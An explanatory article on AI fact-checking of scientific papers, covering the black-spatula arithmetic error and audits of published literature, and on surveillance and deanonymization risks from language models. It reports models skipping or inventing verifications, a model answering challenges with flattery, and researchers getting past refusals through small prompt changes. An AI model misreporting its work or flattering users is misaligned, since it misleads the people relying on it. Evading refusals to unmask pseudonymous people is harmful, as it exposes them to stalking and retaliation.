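# AI fact-checking: what it could change in research, and the surveillance concerns it raises

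## What it means for a language model to check a fact

AI fact-checking means using language models to test whether statements, references, calculations and arguments are correct. A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to respond in text. In 2023 these systems often invented references. They can now search the scientific literature, open the papers they find, redo calculations and compare a claim with its source. The same abilities raise privacy concerns, because they can also be used to gather and compare documents about a person.

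### One paper, several errors

In autumn 2024, Megan Liu and Erika Schreder of the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and Sicco Brandsma of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published a study in the journal *Chemosphere* on flame retardants in black plastic household goods. Manufacturers put these chemicals into the casings of televisions and computers, and recycling can transfer them to spatulas and toys. The team screened 203 items and found high levels in 17, according to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*.

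The paper also estimated that people take in 34,700 nanograms a day of BDE-209, a flame retardant that the United States has largely banned, from contaminated kitchen utensils. It compared this with the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the amount a person can probably take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The EPA's 2008 entry for BDE-209 gives 0.007 milligrams, or 7,000 nanograms, per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper gave 42,000.

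A multiplication error in *From e-waste to living space*, a 2024 paper on black plastic household items, put a cook's estimated intake of a flame retardant from kitchen utensils at 83 percent of the reference dose, when the correct figure was 8 percent. Newspapers and magazines told their readers to throw the utensils out. The chemist Joe Schwarcz went through the multiplication in McGill University's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, and in December 2024 Liu, Brandsma and Schreder apologized and corrected it. They added in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2024) that the error did not affect their overall conclusion. Finding it required no chemistry, because the paper gave both factors and the wrong product. The episode inspired The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort that uses language models to look for errors in papers.

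The 34,700 figure was also wrong. It relied on a formula from a 2018 study by Kuang and colleagues on how much flame retardant passes from utensils into hot cooking oil. In *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) said that they had misinterpreted the formula and lowered the estimate to 7,900 nanograms a day, about 2 percent of the reference dose. A reader had to open the 2018 study to see this mistake, because rechecking the multiplication would not have exposed it.

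Mark Jones, an industrial chemist who had pressed for a retraction, thinks the second correction still falls short, according to Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction*. The paper presents 34,700 nanograms a day as the median for kitchen utensils, and its authors stand by that description. In *A Failed Quest*, Jones argues that the figure is the mean for all twenty items that went through detailed chemical analysis, including toys and hair accessories. The arithmetic tends to support Jones. He gives the mean concentration for the twenty items as 1,095 milligrams per kilogram, which works out to about 34,600 nanograms a day using the calculation in the second correction.

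He also objects to the publicity's claim that 85 percent of the analyzed products contained toxic flame retardants. Seventeen of the twenty did, but the authors had picked those twenty from 203 items because they contained the most bromine, an element in these flame retardants. Seventeen is about 8 percent of all 203. The authors answer that such screening is normal practice because it directs the expensive analysis to the items most likely to contain the chemicals. The numbers are all correct, and the dispute is over how readers will understand the claim.

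### Four jobs under one name

People use "fact-checking" for at least four different jobs, and the utensil paper called for all of them.

One way a language model can check a fact is to recall it from memory. Asked for the EPA's reference dose for BDE-209, a model might know the answer, as a toxicologist might. But the remembered answer can be outdated. According to the EPA's entry, an earlier assessment in 1987 set the dose at 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A model whose training text contained both that value and the current one could return either.

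Another is finding a source, which means locating the EPA entry or the 2018 study and confirming that it exists and is the right document.

The next step is to judge whether a source supports a claim, which people easily confuse with judging whether the claim is true. Ordinary fact-checking weighs a claim against everything known. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026), a prototype tool for peer reviewers, checks only whether the cited work supports the sentence, whatever other studies have found. The two judgments can differ because a true statement can cite a paper that does not support it, and a false one can accurately report its source. Mocan and colleagues describe a case in which an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers, gaining authority from citation alone.

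The last job is finding an error inside an argument, a table or a dataset, where there may be nothing to look up. The multiplication and the 85 percent are examples, as is Jones's further objection that the second correction bases its estimate on the grips of four utensils, though grips hardly touch hot oil. A calculator is enough to check the multiplication, but somebody who knows the subject has to judge whether a grip can stand in for the part that touches the food.

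Skill at one of these jobs is weak evidence of skill at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same fifteen models on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 31 percent on factual questions from memory and 73 percent on questions for which it could search. OpenAI's o3 got 75 percent with search, but only 36 percent on a test of whether its answers stayed within a document it had been given. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on both memory and search, but scored 69 percent on the document test, behind the 74 percent of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the question sets differ in difficulty, these changes in rank are better evidence than the gaps between one model's scores. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the reasons that performance differs between tasks remain.

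A model that checks a fact from memory depends heavily on what its training text contained and how often. Judging whether a source supports a claim depends on close reading, because the facts are on the page and the difficulty lies in scope, units and small qualifying words. Finding an error in an argument is harder to direct, since nobody has marked where it might be. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* warns that a model with web access, asked to weigh the evidence on a medical question, may simply locate the published review that contains the conclusion. Its answer will be right, but the test will have measured search instead of judgment.

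A language model that can produce a right answer may not be able to recognize one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that much work on self-correcting models assumes that verifying an answer is easier than producing it. Its experiments with made-up facts found a clear gap between the two abilities, but only for a certain range of exposure to a fact during training. The paper also cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

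### How a model answers, without search and with it

During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. After training, those numbers stay fixed and the model has no copy of the text to consult. Given a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The process is the same whether the training text contained the answer a thousand times or never, so a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes a hallucination as text that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. One kind that matters especially to researchers is the fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist.

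With search, the model first writes a query. Ordinary software sends the query to a search engine or a database of papers and adds the text that comes back to the model's input. The model then answers using that text, and may search again if it isn't enough. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it can greatly improve accuracy. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o hallucinated citations 78 to 90 percent of the time, while OpenScholar, a system that answers from papers it retrieves, cited about as accurately as human experts. The search may still return the wrong page, the model may misread the right one, or the page itself may be wrong, as the utensil paper was, but the reader can open the page and check it.

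An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself, such as searching, opening pages and running code. Most of what separates it from a chatbot is the program around it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls this program scaffolding, code that gives the model structure, memory and access to tools. The model proposes a step, the code carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step.

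### How an agent checks a paper

A checker is a language model used to test whether claims, references, calculations or arguments are correct. It usually starts by breaking the paper into parts. In RefVerifier, pattern-matching code picks out every sentence that contains a citation. A model then splits sentences that cite two works, so that each reference is paired with its own part of the claim. Code also marks hedging words such as "suggests", so that a cautious sentence isn't marked wrong for lacking firm proof.

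Next the tool compares each reference with three large databases of scholarly works and marks it as suspicious if, for example, the title and the authors do not belong together. Then it tries to download the cited paper. In a test on 992 references, it obtained the full text of 57.6 percent overall, but only 35 percent in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere on the web, so the tool could not check claims against them, however good the model.

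If the model has the text, it searches for the passages that bear on the claim and returns one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported, or not enough information. It adds an explanation, and a human reviewer decides. Errors in earlier steps carry over into later ones. Mocan and colleagues found that 73 percent of a model's verdicts were right when they gave it the relevant passages from a test collection, compared with 64 percent when it relied on passages picked by the tool's earlier stages.

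Numbers need different treatment. The system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a model extract each number and record its location in the paper. A second model rereads the number from the quoted passage alone, which guards against misread and invented figures. Fixed code then does the arithmetic for eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table row adds up to its printed total. Finally, another model reads the whole paper for quantities whose values differ between distant pages, and the system discards any finding whose supporting quotation is not in the paper.

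*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system that writes papers and checks its own drafts. Its rule is to "decide in code whatever code can decide," which leaves to models the judgments that require reading, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence. *ScientistOne* (2026) divides the work similarly, with code comparing numbers with the experimental log and a model judging each citation against the abstract of the cited work. Checking against an abstract takes little compute, but it would probably not have revealed the misread formula in the utensil case.

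Older software already tests whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other. Statcheck recomputes measures of statistical significance from the other statistics printed beside them. GRIM tests whether an average is possible. If twenty people each choose a whole number on a rating scale, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 cannot be right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) addresses an error these tests miss, in which a number is real but mislabeled in the paper, as Jones alleges of the 34,700. Its checker searches a project's result files for each number in the paper and accepts a match only if the surrounding text in the file identifies it as the same quantity. It also checks copies of each claim with the value changed, to estimate how often a match would occur by chance.

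The checker produces a list of flags. Each flag is a report that something is wrong, and that report may be mistaken.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker examines 400 published papers, 20 of which contain a serious error. The base rate, or how common errors are before any checking, is 5 percent. The checker flags 16 of the 20 faulty papers, so its recall, the share of real errors it finds, is 80 percent. It also flags 38 of the 380 sound papers, and these flags are false alarms. Of its 54 flags, 16 are right, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 30 percent.

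Now run the same checker over 400 first drafts, half of which contain a serious error.

| | Published papers | First drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a real error | 20 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Real errors flagged | 16 | 160 |
| False alarms | 38 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 30% | 89% |

The checker has not changed. It still finds four errors in five and still wrongly flags one sound paper in ten. Only the base rate has moved, and precision moves with it:

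precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

where the false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers that the checker flags. For nine flags in ten to be right among the published papers, with recall unchanged, it could afford one false alarm in 380 sound papers. An author with a rough draft may happily put up with a tool that would bury a journal editor in groundless accusations.

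Accuracy alone does not show any of this. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 380 of the 400 published papers, or 95 percent, but would be useless. Rahman and colleagues caution that the standard measures can mislead when one kind of answer heavily outnumbers the other. Each measure also requires someone to have settled which errors are real, and in the utensil case the authors and their critic still disagree about that.

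### Where surveillance comes in

A fact-checking tool needs text to check, and much of that text comes from people or is about them. The company that owns the tool can see what researchers ask and upload. A user can find out things about other people, including, in some cases, who is behind an anonymous account. A university, journal, employer or government can run the tool on the work and statements of people it has power over.

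## The dispute over cheap checking in research

Researchers disagree about how cheap AI fact-checking will affect science. Some expect authors and journals to catch most errors before publication, and then to check the papers already in print. Others expect many plausible but mistaken error reports, less careful reading, and more work for the few people who can tell which errors are real.

### The case that checking was the scarce step

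The argument for AI checking starts from the view that peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers to read a manuscript before accepting it, misses too many errors. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Journals seldom fix errors after publication. They retracted about four papers in every ten thousand in 2018 and about twenty in 2022. Many mistakes are too minor for a retraction and need only a correction, but corrections are scarce too, at least in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) explains in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that word of a known mistake in the field usually passes among specialists and never reaches print. He had long wondered about a calculation in his own 2023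 paper, and his co-author had found a faulty step in one of its proofs. Some months later, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pointed to the same step.

Hopeful researchers blame these failures on a shortage of labor. The physicist Malinowski, who used several AI models to check his own old papers in 2026, splits peer review into two jobs. One is to judge whether a result matters, which reviewers do gladly because people like giving their opinions. The other is to verify the work, ideally claim by claim, which takes so long that reviewers skim, spot-check and look closely only where something seems odd. The raw data for one of his papers had been online for nine years, and he is fairly sure that nobody had rerun the analysis until a model did. The model also found a mistake in his error-bar formula that his reviewers and collaborators had all missed.

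Journals once wrote this shortage into their rules. In a talk on using AI agents to check papers in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints, Madeleine Udell of Stanford University cites principles that the journal *Mathematical Programming* set out in 1991. Results had to justify the claims, and authors had to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, but referees did not have to reproduce them. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) argues that the standard can stay as it is, because what has changed is "who can afford to perform the check."

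Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the cost of finding errors in papers that evaluate public policies. In their test, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. They also argue that checking must be automated soon, because AI can now produce such papers from start to finish and nobody can check thousands of them by hand.

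The argument also depends on flags being easy to test. If a model reports that a lemma, a small result on the way to a theorem, fails when n = 2, and shows why, Castillo-Ramirez can confirm that in a few minutes, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement. Certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks, since he would have to go through every step. A mathematician can therefore use a checker without trusting it. The stricter alternative is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Castillo-Ramirez thinks that putting every paper through Lean would be slow, expensive and, in most cases, more than anyone needs. He also warns that a paper may still be wrong when the model finds nothing.

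Outside mathematics this step is weaker. Nobody can confirm in a few minutes that an experiment needed another control group.

Castillo-Ramirez therefore proposes that journals run a model on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objection it raises. Mistakes are easiest to fix then, because no reader has relied on them and the author can still change the text quietly. For published papers, he would like a public record, linked to each paper, of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Udell would still have people decide how severe an error is, whether a result is new and whether to publish. Her agents would provide evidence and open questions, but never a score.

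### Two early attempts

Volunteers set up the Black Spatula Project after the utensil error to find out how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which combination of model and instructions works best. They try out instructions on papers, including some with known flaws, and record the results in shared spreadsheets. People with expertise in a field sign up to judge whether the flagged errors are real. The project looks for errors ranging from arithmetic slips and unsuitable methods to unsupported conclusions and invalid citations. It prefers files in LaTeX, the typesetting code that many scientists write in, because converting a PDF can garble the formulas.

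According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the volunteers had analyzed about 500 papers by early 2025. Each analysis cost between 15 cents and several dollars, depending on the paper's length and the number of queries.

A second project, YesNoError, checked papers in large numbers from the start. Its public dashboard, *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, lists 40,318 papers processed in data from 2025, at an average of 30 cents and 30 seconds per analysis. According to heise online, several agents work on a paper at the same time, each looking for a particular type of error, and OpenAI's o1 model combines their findings into one report. The project issued its own cryptocurrency token and planned to pay people in cryptocurrency to check the possible errors it flagged, through a research platform called ResearchHub.

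These prices make auditing every published paper look affordable. YesNoError counts more than 90 million of them, and checking each one once at 30 cents would cost about $27 million.

But the price depends on what the check involves. Of the 1,333 papers with flags on the dashboard, 1,256 had a flag about the writing, such as a drug name spelled two ways, and only 180 had one about the mathematics. One methodological flag concerns a study that gave mice bacteria engineered to produce a hormone. According to the flag, no group of mice received the same bacteria without the engineering, so the study cannot fully separate the hormone's effect from that of the bacteria. The objection is sensible, but a specialist would have to decide how much it matters. These flags all come from reading the text, whereas Udell's agents rebuild the experiments from the paper and run the original code, which takes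 about 40 minutes a paper.

### An audit of everything in print

The best-known article on auditing the whole scientific literature is *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025), by Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral student at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. They point out that software already checks parts of the literature. Commercial services scan millions of figures for duplication and manipulation. Other programs look for "tortured phrases," garbled wording that is a sign of paper mills, which sell quick publication to academics who need it for their careers. Kaurov and Oreskes argue that models that can reason about mathematics and logic will find subtler flaws, and that a global audit could follow soon, given enough computing power and access to full texts.

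They expect AI fact-checking to find some outright fraud and many more ordinary errors. It would also show that a good deal of published work has little consequence and that other researchers seldom or never cite it. Scientists know this but rarely publicize it.

Kaurov and Oreskes argue that even an accurate audit could damage public trust in science. People who know research mainly through university press releases expect a run of discoveries, so learning how much of it is routine might be as jarring as learning of fraud. An AI auditor may also seem impartial, and may be so, which would add weight to its findings in a disinformation campaign. The first to run the audit might be a government watchdog, an anti-science group or a corporation that wants to undermine trust in science, among others. An outsider with a grievance could mislead people using only true findings, by leaving out how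 many of the errors were harmless.

Kaurov and Oreskes want scientists to prepare the public and then lead the audit themselves, before others do. To prepare the public, scientists should describe themselves as contributors to a slow collective effort, and universities and publishers should drop the incentives that push everyone to exaggerate. The audit's findings would then look like science correcting itself. The audit would be easier to carry out than the preparation, because any well-funded academy could start one, but a university that stopped exaggerating would lose attention to rivals that had not. Kaurov and Oreskes do not explain who would make them all stop together.

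Identifying a bad paper also does not remove it from the literature. Kaurov and Oreskes studied a widely cited safety review of the weedkiller glyphosate. Documents from lawsuits against Monsanto revealed that the company's employees had ghostwritten the review, but it continued to influence citations, policy documents and Wikipedia pages afterward. If an audit only published a list of errors, many of the papers on it could remain influential too.

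### Mistakes that pass for findings

By November 2026 an audit of the kind they foresaw was circulating on X. Casey Handmer had used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine astrophysics papers and said he had found nearly a thousand major errors in highly cited work, most of them still uncorrected. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the audit covered about 50,000 papers, but nearly all of them got only a shallow screening for things like copied text and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The count of 872 major errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, the 200 most cited and another 459. That is more than one major error per paper, which gives readers reason to question what the audit counted as "major."

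Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the audit's claims. The first concerned a 2015 paper that simulates how the share of heavy elements in a galaxy relates to the galaxy's mass. According to the audit, the paper's agreement with observations depended on mixing different calibrations, the formulas that turn measured light into an amount of heavy elements. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a single calibration, which specialists generally avoid because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain.

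Torrey examined only a few entries, on papers he already knew, so his verdicts cannot be used to estimate what share of the 872 is wrong. They do show that a false alarm can now use the right vocabulary and point to a real technical issue, so that only someone who knows the field's habits can see that the issue does not amount to an error. Torrey saw this quickly, but most of the people who read the post on X could not have.

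Malinowski, an enthusiast, ran into the same difficulty. When he asked two strong models to reproduce a simulation from his doctoral work, two of the plots did not match. The models had caused both mismatches. When he told them to keep working, they found the bug behind one mismatch within five minutes, and he then discovered that he had once made the same error. The other mismatch remained until he read the code and suspected that the simulation was too small. Without his help, the result would have looked like a failed replication of a sound paper. Claude Fable, a newer model, later reproduced every plot on its first attempt, so this kind of mistake is becoming rarer, but it is still hard to recognize.

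When simply asked to break a paper into claims and verify each one, earlier models also skipped or made up many of the verifications, which is hard to notice. Malinowski had to build a program around them to make sure they covered every claim, but Claude Fable did the whole job from one prompt.

### When a tool is usually right

Professional fact-checkers raised objections early. In May 2023, the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on 40 claims that its staff had already rated. PolitiFact concluded that the chatbot lacked current knowledge and told users what they wanted to hear. Web search has largely fixed the first problem, but the second remains. It matters more for a checker than for most tools because an author who asks whether a paper is sound already has an answer in mind.

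Fact-checkers use the tools, within limits. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers about Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, and about AI programs that draft such notes. The fact-checkers thought both could support professional work but not replace it.

Another risk is that people stop checking a tool that is usually right. Obvious falsehoods are easy to catch, but the serious mistakes are found among answers that are nearly all correct, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. A hypothetical example shows how a better tool could leave more errors in place. Suppose people catch every error in the answers they check. If a tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and its wary users check nine answers in ten, the errors they miss make up 10 percent × 10 percent = 1 percent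 of all answers. If a better tool is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but its users relax and check one answer in five, the errors they miss make up 2 percent × 80 percent = 1.6 percent.

Whether this happens depends on how much less people check. If users of the better tool still checked three answers in five, only 0.8 percent of all answers would be uncaught errors, and the users would save a good deal of time. The over-trust argument is therefore about human behavior, and evidence about a model's accuracy cannot settle it.

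Axios draws its evidence on behavior mostly from outside research. A March 2026 paper on service workers found that they failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Peer reviewers are in a similar position, since most work anonymously and few people compare their reports with errors found later. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed were mistaken, and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery. Knowing the subject does not protect people either, since the New York Times found invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

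People can trust a checker too much in two ways. An editor may treat a clean report as proof that a paper is correct, which Castillo-Ramirez warns against, or a reader may treat a flag as a proven error, as many readers of the astrophysics audit presumably did.

### More papers, and the same readers

Skeptics also doubt that checking is getting cheaper in the way that counts. Scientific filters such as peer review always relied on papers being expensive to produce, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026). AI has cut that expense, and the paper argues that the cost of verifying has not fallen to a comparable degree. The system holds only as long as

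cost of checking one paper × number of papers ≤ the field's total capacity to check

If checking a paper takes ten hours and a field can spare 10,000 hours a year, it can check 1,000 papers. If submissions then triple to 3,000, each check has to take a third as long, or two-thirds of the papers will go unchecked.

Reviewers also can no longer use polished prose as a quick sign of quality. Polished, complex prose used to go with stronger work, but among papers that scientists write with language models the relationship has reversed, according to research in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). De Vaan, one of the researchers, says evaluators now face more papers, including weaker ones that "look really good on the outside."

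Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models the consequences mathematically. In the model, readers with limited time ignore papers by authors with too little reputation, trust those by authors with plenty and verify the ones in between. As writing comes to take less effort than reading, the middle group shrinks, so readers ignore more of the lesser-known authors and trust more of the established ones without checking. If writing takes no effort, the share of papers that anyone verifies falls to zero, and a paper's impact depends only on its author's reputation. Udell, who is hopeful about agents, warns of much the same outcome.

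Readers can ask an AI to summarize the flood of papers, and Kuhle's model covers that too. Summaries are reliable only if the errors in the underlying papers are sufficiently independent of each other. Independence matters for checkers as well. If two checkers each miss an error one time in five, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it one time in 25. If both run on the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second check adds little. Kuhle finds that once the number of authors writing their papers with the same AI passes a threshold, summaries pass on that AI's errors, and AI review rejects the original research that could have corrected them.

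His results depend on his assumption that writing gets cheaper faster than reading does. A 90-fold fall in the price of finding errors is evidence against that assumption, if the fall carries over from test papers to real ones and if a checker's reading can replace a person's.

### Two questions of fact

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the checkers are right often enough, and the evidence on that has changed within months. In May 2026 *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* called automated verification weak because models missed too many errors. By September Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott reported that the best model found nearly all the errors in one part of their test. That result addresses missed errors better than false alarms, which were the problem with the astrophysics audit.

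The other question is who does the work of following up the flags. According to heise online, Steve Newman, who started the Black Spatula Project, said its biggest bottleneck was finding experts to verify errors. Udell's 50 audits produced 1,105 candidate findings. At 40 minutes each, the audits would take about 33 hours of computing. If an expert needed half an hour for each finding, checking them all would take more than 550 hours. Udell proposes that authors respond to a finding before anyone circulates it.

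Asking researchers to respond to flagged errors works best before publication, when a journal can make a reply a condition of acceptance. Nobody has that leverage over researchers whose paper came out in 2015. In the astrophysics case, specialists like Torrey did the follow-up in their own time, after the list was public. Durrett complains that people ended up correcting the mistakes of an AI that was meant to correct theirs.

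## The dispute over surveillance

Checking a paper means reading it, connecting it with other documents and confirming that the connections hold. Compiling a file on a person takes the same work. Until recently there were too few people to do either, so errors stayed in print, and most people's records, posts and conversations went unread. AI may end this shortage, which those who fear surveillance think protected everybody from being monitored.

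### Collecting and understanding

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying with the example of a private detective. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where that person went, what they bought and whom they talked to. A detective hired to spy on them hides a microphone and reports what they said.

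Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap years ago, because they record people's activities anyway and companies keep the records. Anyone who holds the records can also search the past without a suspect in mind, for instance by listing every red sedan that used a road last month. Spying on conversations stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

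Suppose an agency holds a million hours of recorded calls. A listener working eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would get through 1,840 hours, so the agency would need about 540 listeners for a year, plus more time to compare the calls. If a model could summarize an hour of talk for five cents, summarizing all the calls would cost $50,000.

Schneier expected language models to take over this work. The models' owners could then ask who had discussed a topic in the past month, who was planning to attend a protest, or whose instructions other people kept passing on. He granted that the tools missed important things and got others wrong, but said that human listeners do too, and that the software, unlike a person, can be copied a million times. He also thought the harm would start before anyone acted on a report, since people who know they are being watched conform and censor themselves.

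Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applies the argument to governments in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that dictators are limited by the people who carry out their orders, many of whom will only go so far, and that using AI in their place would remove this limit. He predicts that a powerful enough system could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. His prediction concerns future systems, whereas Schneier's required only AI that could summarize well.

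Amodei's worry about democracies is more specific. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but he thinks the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating it. The volume of talk used to be an obstacle, but AI could transcribe and interpret the recordings and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He wants new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, and regards mass surveillance of a country's own people as entirely illegitimate.

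A month later, Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is harmless alone, but AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. He was explaining why Anthropic would not let the Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. That refusal led to a lawsuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*.

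Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject because Anthropic supplies Claude to US intelligence agencies. He supports its use for lawful foreign intelligence. But he also counts AI companies among the potential abusers, because they control the models and the data centers and interact with huge numbers of users every day.

### Practical obscurity

Amodei thinks people are losing what American lawyers call practical obscurity, the privacy they have when facts about them are public but too scattered for anyone to assemble.

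In 1989, the US Supreme Court introduced the idea that assembling public facts can invade a person's privacy even if each fact alone does not. Davis (2001) recounts the case in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*. A reporter was investigating a company that had won defense contracts, allegedly in exchange for contributions to a congressman. The reporter asked the FBI, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the criminal record of a man whom a state commission had identified as one of the owners. An appeals court ruled for the reporter, reasoning that the FBI could not claim privacy for a compilation of records that were public at the agencies they came from. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because it saw "a vast difference" between what somebody might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place.

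Pseudonymous accounts have a related kind of obscurity, because anyone can read the posts but nothing on the page connects them with a name. Finding the real person behind such an account, called deanonymization, used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe practical obscurity as the assumption that deanonymization is possible in theory but too costly to do broadly. They conclude that this assumption "no longer holds," after experiments in which agents identified people from online profiles for one to four dollars each. However, they expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify than their test profiles.

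The concern is that AI has made clues far cheaper to follow, not that models detect clues a good investigator would miss. This affects a student who complains about a supervisor under a made-up name more than a dissident whom a state badly wants to find. The student was safe mainly because nobody would have paid to find out who it was, while the dissident had little obscurity to lose because the state could always afford an investigator.

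### Why accuracy matters

The models of 2023 were poor at investigating people. A model that invents references will also invent biographies, and a user who has to check every detail by hand saves little work.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose that identifying an account's owner takes five inferences, such as the person's town, field, employer, age and a conference they attended, and that a single mistake leads to the wrong person. If a model gets each inference right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). At 98 percent per inference, it gets all five right 90 percent of the time. Checking also helps. Lermen and colleagues had a model recheck the leading candidates, and their system could decline to name anyone when the evidence was weak.

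Accuracy matters even more in a search through a whole population, because the targets are rare. Suppose a tool searches a million people, 100 of whom are plotting a crime, and finds 90 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of everyone else, it flags about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are plotting a crime. If the false-alarm rate falls to one in 10,000, it flags about 100 innocent people, and nearly half of those flagged are plotters. A police force could investigate 190 people but not 10,000. Mass searches that were once a waste of effort therefore become practical as accuracy improves.

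This does not make an inaccurate tool safe. A government that doesn't mind accusing innocent people can use one anyway.

### The companies' defense

AI companies answer that they have built in protections. OpenAI (2025) says it leaves websites that mainly compile personal information out of its training data and masks personal details that remain. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, and people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' answers. OpenAI also trains its models to decline some requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, "even if publicly available." Firms and universities can buy accounts under separate contracts, which commonly rule out training on their data.

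Filtering training data limits only what a model learns in training. An agent with web search can still look a person up when asked and compile a file on them.

OpenAI introduced the opt-out within weeks of a temporary Italian ban on ChatGPT in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It lets users keep their content out of training, but under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company still collects what they type and upload, monitors it for misuse and may disclose personal data to authorities, for example when the law requires it. The administrators of a business account can also gain access to its users' content.

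Refusals are the one protection aimed directly at stopping AI from investigating people. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the experiments, Lermen calls them useful but limited. An investigation consists of tasks like summarizing a profile and ranking a list of candidates, each of which looks like ordinary use. Agents sometimes refused to help the researchers, but small changes to the prompt got around this. Refusals also offer little protection when people run open models on their own computers, since they can remove the safeguards and no company is monitoring them. A stalker and a reporter can also type the same request, a problem that better training may not solve.

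### When the facts were already public

Davis, who directed a center for freedom of information, is another critic of the surveillance argument. He thinks the Supreme Court got practical obscurity wrong. In his view, its doctrine makes a public document private merely because it is hard to find, and treats a computer that makes it easy to find as a reason to withhold it. He quotes a scenario from Harry Hammitt, an expert on the Freedom of Information Act, in which a news organization could legally send reporters to courthouses and police stations around the country, type the criminal records into a database and look up anyone by name.

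In 1989, the expense of building such a database itself protected people's privacy. The Court's ruling let a government agency withhold its compilation, but in Hammitt's scenario nothing stops a private party from building another. An AI agent can now do part of that work, at least for online records, so the legal protection covers much less than it once seemed to.

Davis's stronger point is that the decision hurt reporters. The man's criminal record might have helped a reporter examine how a congressman used his influence, but the Court held that it would reveal nothing directly about the government's conduct. Davis examined more than 60 lower-court opinions that relied on the decision and found that judges had used it to withhold a wide range of documents. One court wanted compelling evidence that an agency was acting illegally before it would give the public interest much weight, so a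 reporter would need evidence of wrongdoing to obtain the documents that might prove it.

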